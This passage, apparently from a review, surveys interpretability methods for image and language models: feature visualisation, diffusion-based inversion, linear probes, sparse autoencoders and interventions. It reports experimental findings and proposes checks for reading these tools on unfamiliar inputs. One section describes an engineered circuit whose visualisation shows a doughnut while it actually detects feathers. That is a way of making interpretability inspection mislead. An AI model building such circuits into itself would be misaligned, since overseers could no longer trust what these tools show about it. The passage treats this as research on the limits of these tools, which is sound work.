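Without the penalty, the search tends to produce images that look like static. An activation is a single number, so a 299 × 299 colour image can change in at least 268,202 independent directions with almost no effect on the activation. Most of the images that activate the unit equally strongly don't look like anything recognisable.

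To get recognisable pictures, some methods blur the image or penalise abrupt changes between pixels. Others shift and rotate it randomly between steps (jitter), so a pattern remains only if it excites the unit in several positions. MACO, the method in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), keeps the strength of each spatial frequency at its value in a typical photograph and adjusts only the phases, which control where patterns appear.

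Each aid brings in structure that the unit may not respond to. The earlier unit has output 0.1*c* + 2*f*, where *c* is the strength of a coarse shape and *f* the strength of a fine texture. If the penalty is (*c*² + *kf*²)/2, with weight λ, the best image has *c* = 0.1/λ and *f* = 2/(λ*k*). With *k* = 1, the image contains 20 times as much texture as shape. With *k* = 400, which strongly favours smoothness, it contains 20 times as much shape as texture. The same unit would therefore look like a texture detector in the first image and a shape detector in the second.

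Zhou and colleagues produced a similar effect in a real network. They generated images that excited one feature about equally (activations between 16.1 and 17.7) while pushing them increasingly hard to match a fixed text description. The content of the images changed greatly. Very different images can therefore produce about the same activation, and here the text determined which one appeared.

A generator trained on photographs is an even stronger aid. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, object that using one makes it unclear which parts of the image come from the classifier and which from the generator.

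### Pictures of a doughnut from a feather unit

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualisation can be unrelated to a unit's normal behaviour. They built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a doughnut when visualised.

Their circuit contains a feather unit *F*, a doughnut unit *D* and a small classifier *E*, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. In simplified form, the new unit computes

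A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)),

where *k* is a large constant. Suppose *k* is 100 and a photograph of feathers gives *F* = 8 and *D* = 1. Then *E* is 1, the doughnut term is zero and *A* is 8. During visualisation, *E* is 0, so the feather term is zero and the gradient leads towards doughnuts.

Geirhos and colleagues replaced the whole last layer of Inception-V1, an early ImageNet classifier, with circuits of this kind, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The circuits work because visualisations look so unlike photographs that the small classifier distinguished the two 99.5% of the time. A second method, which did not need the small classifier, gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

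An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a circuit by accident, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They made visualisations for its classes and compared the activations with those for photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualisations scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, which means that the activations for a synthetic cat were no closer to those for a photograph of a cat than the activations for a photograph of a pizza were. The similarity rose in the last third.

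This result undermines an inference from Badger's pictures, because a synthetic image can strongly excite the unit for a class even when the image's representations in most layers are nothing like those of the class's training photographs. However, the test covered only last-layer units in one network, with one visualisation method.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the images that excite a unit most and least don't determine its response to anything else. Suppose two units both reach their maximum of 10 on the same furry pattern and their minimum of 0 on the same grey one. The first could respond to a circuit board with 9 and the second with 1. Guessing 5 for every new image is never wrong by more than 5, and they proved that no method of reading the visualisations can guarantee a smaller error. This holds for neural networks in general, and even knowing that the unit's response function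 is convex doesn't help.

However, the theorem covers only the worst case. Units in real networks could still behave more predictably, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

### Can people predict a unit's response?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well synthetic images help people predict what excites a unit in Inception-V1. Participants saw reference images for a unit and chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs that strongly excite the unit, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. With only one reference image, they were right 65% of the time with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph.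 Participants who knew about convolutional networks did no better than the others.

Synthetic images therefore carry some information about a unit. Photographs may have an advantage here because the test images are also photographs, but people usually use the visualisations to predict how a unit will respond to photographs.

In one test, synthetic images gave people no detectable advantage over alternatives such as photographs in predicting what causes a unit to respond. Supporters of feature visualisation argue that it isolates the cause of a response, whereas photographs contain things that merely occur together, such as a dog's eyes and its face. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this by showing crowdworkers two versions of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different region,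 and asking which would excite the unit more. They were right 67% of the time with synthetic images as a reference, 66% to 67% with the alternatives, and 60% with no reference images.

In a larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses across nine networks and found that photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every network. The synthetic images worked significantly better for an adversarially robust ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, which agrees with the clearer inversions that Engstrom and colleagues got from robust networks. The first tests used the photographs that excite each unit most and least. When the researchers made the choice slightly harder by using less extreme photographs, accuracy with synthetic images fell close to chance in both networks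 they tried.

Even these scores may be too high. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-choice test but replaced the strongly exciting references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32. They could still use the weakly exciting references to rule out an answer. Subtracting these baselines reverses the order of the two networks. ResNet-50's original score of 83% is 23 points above its baseline, while the transformer's 80% is about 26 points above.

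Colin and colleagues therefore designed tests that people couldn't pass by ruling out a wrong answer. People saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps showing where a feature was active in them. They then either clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into many separate components.

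On the clicking test, where chance is 50, a ViT-B classifier scored 86 and DINOv2, a model of about the same size, scored 71. Yet people were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, even though their descriptions of those features agreed the least. How clear a picture seems is evidently a poor guide to how well people understand the feature. Because everyone saw all the aids together, the study can't show how much the synthetic images contributed.

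All these experiments tested on ImageNet photographs. Someone who can predict how a fur unit responds to photographs of animals may not be able to predict how it responds to a circuit board.

### Clearer pictures from newer methods

VITAL instead adjusts an image until its activations at several layers are distributed much like those of real photographs from a class. Görgün and colleagues compared it with three other methods on ResNet-50. They checked whether the network assigned each image to the intended class, and whether CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, did too.

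| Method | ResNet-50 gives the intended class | CLIP gives the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard visualisation | 21% | 7% |
| MACO | 29% | 13% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 30% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% |

CLIP recognised 69% of the real photographs. DeepInversion and VITAL images scored almost equally well on ResNet-50, although the VITAL images were much easier to recognise.

On a two-dimensional map of the penultimate representations of five dog breeds, images from the standard method formed a single clump away from all the real dogs. DeepInversion's images fell into the right clusters, even though it was hard to see a dog in them. Such maps distort distances, but the result is further evidence that you can't tell from an image's appearance where its representation lies. VITAL's images landed at the centres of the clusters, which is less surprising because its search copied the activation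 statistics of real photographs.

Zhou and colleagues used a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. Their method, EnergyDPS, nudges each step towards a higher activation. It aims to draw images with probability

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x)),

where p(x) is the image's probability under the diffusion model and β sets the strength of the nudge. Suppose wings appear in 10% of natural images and excite a feature with strength 2, while all other images give 0. With β = 1, the share with wings rises to 0.1e² / (0.1e² + 0.9), or about 45%.

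Four people scored images for 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on how clearly each set showed a shared concept. On a scale from 1 to 4, EnergyDPS averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92. But Zhou and colleagues had matched the two methods' activations, so by that measure MACO's less clear images represented the features about as well. The extra clarity of the EnergyDPS images came largely from the diffusion model.

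The diffusion model can also hide what a feature responds to. If static has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ under the model, it will practically never appear in the results, even if it excites the feature ten times as strongly as wings do. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that favouring natural images may miss unnatural patterns that affect the network. Those may be the patterns of interest when the inputs are unfamiliar.

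### Diffusion models that invert a layer

*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) uses a diffusion model to recover whole photographs from the last layer that still has a grid of positions. The diffusion model's weights stay fixed, and an additional network, trained on ImageNet, steers it using the layer's output. Because generation starts from random noise, the model can produce several different images from the same representation.

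They reconstructed 10,000 photographs from the representations of each of three classifiers: ResNet-50, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt and the transformer SwinV2. To see how much they had recovered, they fed each reconstruction back into the classifier. They also generated pictures from the class name alone.

| Classifier | Cosine similarity to original representation | Same top class as the original | Correct class from name alone |
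|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 63% | 68% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 71% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 72% |

The last two columns measure slightly different things, but they show why a matching class is weak evidence of recovery. A diffusion model can draw a convincing toucan when given the word "toucan".

A decoder can't reliably reproduce a particular toucan's position or the background colour unless the layer kept that information. The layers of ConvNeXt and SwinV2 must have kept it, because their reconstructions usually got such details right. Mahaut and Baroni found that colour and texture no longer determine which pictures lie close together in ConvNeXt's late layers, but evidently a decoder can still recover some of that information. ResNet-50's reconstructions had the right layout but often the wrong colours and textures.

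Averaging the layer's output over positions made the reconstructions much worse. Cosine similarity fell to between 0.09 and 0.18, and only 18% to 23% of the pictures kept their top class. Many still looked like reasonable photographs, partly because Neukirch and colleagues had to rely much more on a text prompt asking for a "high-quality, detailed, and professional image". Much of their detail was therefore invented.

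Other classifiers recognised the reconstructions about as often as the network they came from did. ConvNeXt assigned the original class to 60% of ResNet-50's reconstructions and SwinV2 to 65%, compared with 63% for ResNet-50 itself. By contrast, Feather and colleagues had found that other networks generally failed to recognise images made by a pixel search. The diffusion model probably explains much of the difference, since it produces natural-looking objects that any ImageNet classifier can identify.

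Neukirch and colleagues also developed a way to isolate the effect of one part of a representation. They reduced that part to a quarter of its strength and generated images from the original and altered versions, using the same random noise for both. They repeated this with five noise samples and took the median difference at each pixel to find which regions changed. For a photograph of a bird, reducing one part changed the sky, and reducing another changed the bird's head and breast. The alteration must have caused the differences, although how they look still depends on the diffusion model.

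A small test on artworks is the closest to Badger's question. Reconstructions from ConvNeXt kept what the pictures showed, but their style differed from the originals more than in reconstructions of photographs. ConvNeXt may have pulled the artworks towards its training data or just filtered out the brushwork. The inverter is just as plausible a cause, because it was trained only on ImageNet.

Comparing several kinds of inverter can help show which parts of an image come from the inverter. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) inverts the same representations in three ways: by adjusting pixels directly, by adjusting the weights of an initially random convolutional network that outputs an image, and by using a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The random network favours smooth, image-like patterns but has not been trained on photographs. If an animal appears only in the diffusion model's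 images, it may have come from that model rather than from the representation.

### A protocol for reading one picture

Suppose we invert a deep layer for a photograph of a circuit board and get a picture covered in fur. The fur can't be necessary to produce the layer's activations, because the original photograph produces them without it. The following checks would help find out where the fur came from.

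1. **Check the match.** Feed the recovered picture back into the network. Its representation should be far closer to the circuit board's than those of unrelated photographs are.
2. **Restart the search** from several very different images.
3. **Change the prior.** Compare direct pixel search with a diffusion model, preferably adding a generator that has never been trained on photographs.
4. **Change the network.** Repeat the search on an untrained copy, on a copy trained on the same photographs from different random weights, and on one trained on photographs without animals.
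5. **Find photographs that excite the same unit.** Include some that excite it moderately, because the strongest examples may all show the same thing.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies some of these checks to features inside a diffusion model. For one feature, the method produced human figures from different random starts at two stages of image generation. The dataset images that activated the feature also showed people, which is good evidence that it responds to them. At a third stage, the method returned only plain images resembling its own prior, so they are weak evidence of what the feature does there.

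For the circuit board, different results would support different conclusions.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Fur appears from some starts but not others | The layer doesn't determine whether there is fur, and the search filled it in |
| Fur appears only with the diffusion model | The diffusion model probably supplied it |
| Fur appears in the untrained network too | Training isn't needed to produce it, so suspect the architecture or the search |
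| Fur appears in all the trained networks, even the one that never saw animals | Training on photographs encourages such textures, but animals aren't the cause |
| Fur appears with every start and prior, but only in networks trained on animals | Training on animals made fur an easy match for the circuit board |
| The unit also responds to brushes, carpets and bundles of wire | "Fur" is too narrow a label, and the circuit board may share a texture with all of them |

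The best result for Badger would be fur that appeared with every starting point and prior, but only after training on animals. Filtering could still produce this result if training on animals had taught the layer to represent fine parallel lines and ignore what they belong to. The circuit board's representation might then be far from any animal's in other respects.

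## How far can probes, concept directions and feature dictionaries be trusted on unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers can read features directly from a layer's activations, without synthesising a picture. They mostly use probes, concept directions or feature dictionaries, and they fit all three on familiar data.

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that reads one feature from a representation *h*. To build one for spots, someone labels pictures as spotted or unspotted and fits a weight vector *w* so that the score *w·h* is above a threshold only for the spotted ones.

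A *concept direction* is a direction in the layer that stands for a feature, such as spots. The simplest way to find one is to subtract the average representation of pictures without spots from the average representation of pictures with spots. Researchers can measure how far a representation extends along the direction, or add the direction to a representation and check whether the network responds as it would to a spotted picture.

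A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions *d*ᵢ and rewrites each representation as a combination of a few of them:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where almost all the strengths *z*ᵢ are zero. People or language models name the entries afterwards. Karmacharya and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the 25 training pictures that activated each entry most strongly and asked it what they had in common. Both the directions and their names therefore come from familiar pictures.

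### How each outcome distorts a reading

Suppose a probe for spots has a weight vector of length 1 and a threshold of 5. Its score is the norm (length) of the image's representation times the cosine of the angle between the representation and the probe. For a familiar dalmatian image with a norm of 10 and a cosine of 0.8, the score is 8, so the probe correctly detects spots.

If a layer shrinks the representation of an unfamiliar spotted object to a norm of 3 without changing its direction, the representation scores 2.4 and the probe misses the spots. Dividing this score by the norm gives a cosine of 0.8, the same as for the dalmatian, so a probe that used the cosine with a threshold of 0.5 would detect them.

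That correction works only if shrinkage preserves the representation's direction. If the network's constants add a component of length 6 at right angles to both the original representation and the probe, the norm becomes about 6.7 and the cosine falls to 0.36, so the probe misses the spots again.

Mapping onto the training representations causes the opposite error. If an unspotted circuit board lands exactly on the dalmatian mean, it scores 8 and the probe wrongly reports spots. Dividing by the norm doesn't help, because the board now has the dalmatian's norm and direction. (A spotted object that landed on an unspotted class would produce a false negative instead.)

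An input can also have a large component in a direction that hardly varied in the fitting data. A probe fitted by ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on large weights gives no weight to a coordinate that was always zero in that data, so it ignores that coordinate in new inputs. An SAE's encoder usually starts from random weights and may keep them in such a direction. A leftover weight of 0.2 on a component of length 30 adds 6 to an entry's strength, enough to exceed a threshold of 5 even if the image has no spots. A weight of −0.2 would reduce a correct strength of 8 to 2.

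Such a component may lie in the null space of the classifier's later layers. The tool would then report a feature that has no effect on the classifier's answer.

Filtering leaves only class-relevant features readable. For example, after a layer discards the positions of spots, a probe can still detect the spots, but no probe can recover where they were.

| What the layer does | Example | Score | Error |
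|---|---|---|---|
| Maps onto training representations | Unspotted board at the dalmatian mean | 8 | False positive |
| Shrinks | Spotted object with norm 3 | 2.4 | False negative |
| Leaves a component in unfitted directions | Unspotted object, leftover encoder weight 0.2 | 6 | Either kind, depending on the leftover weight |
| Filters | Two arrangements of the same spots | Equal | Positions unreadable, presence still readable |

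Two dictionaries can also give different results for the same input, depending on how they select concepts. Karmacharya and colleagues used *top-k* SAEs, which keep the *k* largest strengths and set the rest to zero. Such an SAE will usually return about *k* concepts even for an input that resembles none of them, because it ranks the entries against one another. An SAE with fixed thresholds may return no concepts for the same input if the input's representation has shrunk.

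### Probes and dictionaries on shifted data

Much of the direct testing has been on language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted logistic regression probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks on Gemma-2-9B, using either the raw activations or the SAE entries that differed most between the two answers. For eight tasks, they also tested the probes on shifted data, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE probes often generalised worse than the raw-activation probes.

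In one clear failure, a dictionary entry for mentions of living rooms detected the phrase with an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the phrase itself in French, the entry didn't activate at all. This false negative needn't involve shrinkage, since the model may represent living rooms in another direction when the text is French. Dividing by the norm can't correct it, because the entry's strength is zero.

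The researchers also asked a language model to rank the entries by relevance, and removed those that seemed to reflect accidents of the training data. On two tasks this raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it, so most of the failure evidently came from entries that had seemed relevant.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested a more abstract feature, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They fitted probes to Gemma 2 on SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. At layer 31, the linear probe classified about 90% of new SQuAD questions correctly, and the best single SAE entries about 80%.

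Neither the linear probe nor the sparse autoencoder (SAE) entries transferred reliably to new datasets. Both did well on simple equations with or without an unknown variable, but the SAE entries did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions, and the linear probe did badly on questions about real and invented celebrities. At layer 20, the SAE's dictionary did contain good entries for some of the new datasets, but the search on SQuAD had picked others. Linear probes fitted with different random seeds were very similar to one another despite the unreliable transfer, so agreement between repeated fits is little reason to trust a reading on new data.

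A probe can fail even when every part of the input is familiar. If every spotted training picture showed a furry animal and every unspotted one showed a car, a probe for spots could fit the pictures perfectly by adding 4 for spots and 4 for fur. A dalmatian would score 8 and a car 0, but a spotted mug would score only 4, and the probe would miss its spots.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied new combinations like this in artificial activations, where they knew the true concepts. Each activation had fewer dimensions than there were concepts, so the concepts' directions had to overlap, which is called *superposition*. The researchers withheld some combinations from training, then tested whether each method could still detect a chosen concept.

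A fresh search for the active concepts in each input, using the true dictionary, gave about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. With up to 500 concepts, an older method that learned its own dictionary reached 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the linear probe. Replacing the SAE's encoder with the fresh search didn't help much, because many directions in the SAE's dictionary were wrong.

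The linear probe also has a limit that better fitting can't remove. Leaving constant factors aside, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that recovering 100 active concepts out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and 20,000 with a linear one. ResNet-50's penultimate layer has 2,048. If it represented anything like that many concepts, a linear probe could be unable to read some that are present. Both concept counts are assumptions, though, and nobody knows the right ones for ResNet-50.

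### What classifiers leave for a new probe to read

All these failures involved tools fitted before the shift. Probes fitted on the unfamiliar classes themselves show how much information about those classes can still be read from the classifier. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from five architecture families on data such as CIFAR-10, using various training settings. They then fitted linear probes on classes the networks had never seen, such as those in CIFAR-100.

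Networks with nearly identical accuracy on familiar pictures could differ markedly in how well the probes did on the new classes. The probes tended to do worse when each familiar class occupied fewer effective dimensions, a measure that gives more weight to the points that matter most for separating classes. This measure predicted the probes' performance much better than accuracy on familiar pictures did.

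Chou and colleagues then examined 20 ImageNet architectures, each with an older and a newer set of published weights. The newer weights were always more accurate on ImageNet. But in architectures where the older weights had higher effective dimension and did better on a related measure called utility, the older weights gave better probes on unfamiliar data.

Filtering would explain this pattern, since a network that discards more of the differences between familiar pictures of the same class may also discard the differences between new classes. The evidence is a correlation across networks, and Chou and colleagues did not examine whether the representations of unfamiliar pictures had moved towards those of the training pictures.

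### Random networks and random dictionaries

A feature that a tool finds may owe little to training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that verbal descriptions of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. But in trained Pythia language models, features in deeper layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the randomised copies, features tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth.

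In a further control, each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, and the descriptions scored close to chance. The score therefore reflects consistent structure in the text, which even a random network can preserve.

An untrained ResNet-50 could serve as a similar control for the circuit board. If a "spots" entry fitted to the untrained network also responds to the board, the board probably contains spot-like patterns.

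Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. One version fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, another kept the directions close to random starting values, and a third fixed the encoder's weights. The restricted SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features.

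Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four kinds of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones.

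That bias matters for unfamiliar inputs because they may well have features that were rare in the fitting data. A dictionary without an entry for a rare feature has to describe it with entries for common ones. The resulting labels could look like a pull towards the training data even if the classifier's representation hadn't moved.

### Interventions that create unfamiliar representations

Researchers often test whether a direction carries a feature by changing the representation along it and seeing whether the output changes as expected. But the altered representation may be one that no input produces.

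*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows the danger with a tiny network. The network turns an input *x* into three numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs the third plus twice the second. The second number is always zero, so the output equals *x*. The first number has no effect on the output.

Now run the network on *x* = 1, but replace the part of its representation along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the part it would have for *x* = 5. This changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction combines the first number, which the output ignores, with the second, which is normally inactive. The output changed only because the second number became 2, a value no input gives it, so the result is misleading evidence that the direction carries the input's value.

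Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model must predict which of two people receives something. They searched one layer for a direction that encoded the order of the two names. Changing the representation along that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. They then removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the next weight matrix's output. This shouldn't matter if the direction is genuine, but the reduction fell to 13.5%. Replacing all the activations of that part of the layer slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name.

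A direction in the residual stream, which adds up the outputs of successive layers, passed the same check. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5% with the ignored part removed.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined three common ways of intervening on representations: adding the difference between two averages, replacing a representation with its SAE reconstruction, and swapping subspaces found by a learned search. All three moved representations away from the natural ones. The researchers don't conclude that the methods are invalid, because a change confined to directions that later layers ignore can be harmless.

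One of their examples shows how a concept direction can mislead. Class A has the representations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class-B vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network changes its answer to A. The change comes from a ReLU unit that adds the first two numbers and subtracts the other two. The sum is 0.5 for the altered vector and zero or less for all four natural ones, so the experiment activated a pathway that natural inputs never use.

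Moving the altered vector to the nearest mixture of class-A vectors, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), switches that unit off. The network then no longer classifies it as A, even though it is the exact average of the two class-A vectors. Mixtures therefore aren't entirely safe either, and there may be no input that produces a given mixture of real representations.

Grant and colleagues also tried a penalty that keeps altered representations near natural ones. It compares each altered vector with the average of natural vectors that have the intended combination of features. In an artificial task with ten classes, they measured how far the set of altered vectors would have to move to match the natural set. This distance was 0.032 with the usual training objective and 0.007 with the penalty. The interventions succeeded more than 99% of the time with either.

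Smaller gaps were also associated with better results on classes left out of the search for directions. Grant and colleagues caution that reducing the gap makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### Concepts as regions

Using a linear probe means assuming that the further an activation lies along a direction, the more of a feature is present. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a different view in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, based on DINOv2. They first built a dictionary of 32,000 concepts. They required each entry to be approximately a mixture of real activations, so that it wouldn't point to a region that no image's activations reach. With at most eight entries per image patch, the dictionary explained more than 88% of the variance.

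For many ImageNet classes, an important dictionary entry responded everywhere except on the object, but stopped responding when the researchers removed the object. Someone who looked only at where the entry was active could easily mistake it for a background detector.

The entries' directions also overlapped more than expected under the usual account, in which features are sparse and nearly perpendicular. Fel and colleagues therefore suggest that concepts are landmarks and the regions around them. The representation of a patch might combine a position among animal landmarks such as "rabbit", one among colours such as "brown" and one among textures such as "fluffy". They call this the *Minkowski Representation Hypothesis*, after the Minkowski sum, which is the set of all points made by adding one point from each of several regions.

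Part of the argument follows from the architecture. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1, so its output must lie within the convex hull of those vectors. The sum of several heads' outputs lies within the sum of their convex hulls. Paths between patch representations were also found to stay near real data when they went through neighbouring points, but not when they went straight across.

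On this view, a probe can be wrong about a representation that is too long. Suppose the "spotted" landmark is the dalmatian mean, which has a norm of 10 and a score of 8. A representation four times as long in the same direction scores 32, which looks like overwhelming evidence of spots, but it is 30 units from the landmark. Adding more of a concept direction can also move a representation past the landmark and out of the region that images occupy.

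Measuring the distance to the landmark would flag both this representation and the shrunken one, which is 7 units away, but not the unspotted board that landed on the landmark.

Fel and colleagues present this as a working hypothesis. They studied only one model, which isn't a classifier, and the argument from attention doesn't apply to convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. They also prove that the final activations alone generally don't determine which regions were added together, so finding the landmarks may require data from inside the attention heads.

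### Checks to run before trusting a reading

The first check is to compare the input's norm and its distance from the nearest training representations with the same measurements for new pictures of familiar kinds. If familiar norms range from 9 to 11, the spotted object's norm of 3 is far outside that range, and its low score is not evidence that it lacks spots. The check should also cover unusually large norms, because Sharma and colleagues found a layer that amplifies unfamiliar inputs.

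A dictionary can help with this check even if its labels are wrong. Karmacharya and colleagues compared each picture's SAE feature strengths with the average for its predicted class across several layers. This separated handwritten digits from ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 98.6% in the vision transformer and 99.8% in ResNet-50. But their score uses cosine similarity, so it may miss a drop that shrinks all the strengths by the same proportion.

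If a layer maps an unfamiliar input to a typical training representation, the input will pass any such check at that layer, so the next step is to check an earlier layer, where the collapse may not have happened yet. In the vision transformer that Karmacharya and colleagues tested, textures, like the corrupted photographs, were easiest to separate in earlier layers. The last layer worked best for one collection of new classes and for artistic renditions, so checking a single layer is not enough.

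A second spots probe on an earlier layer can also help. If the deep probe detects spots in the circuit board but the earlier one doesn't, the deep reading is suspect, though not necessarily wrong, because the earlier layer may not yet represent spots in a form that a linear probe can read.

The most informative check is to refit the probe with unfamiliar pictures included. For circuit boards, this means labelling boards with and without spots, adding some to the fitting data, and testing on the rest. If the new probe succeeds where the old one failed, the layer had the information and the fault was in the old probe. If the new probe also fails, the layer may have lost the information or may represent it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. A nonlinear probe can help distinguish these cases, but no probe will work if spotted and unspotted boards have identical representations.

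The new pictures need to be nearly alike apart from the spots. If all the spotted boards were photographed with one camera, a refitted probe could learn to recognise the camera instead. In a similar case, Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE entry that distinguished human from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82, apparently because the ChatGPT samples more often ended in a full stop. Photographing the same boards before and after painting spots on them would avoid the camera problem. Repeating the refit on an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the result depends on training.
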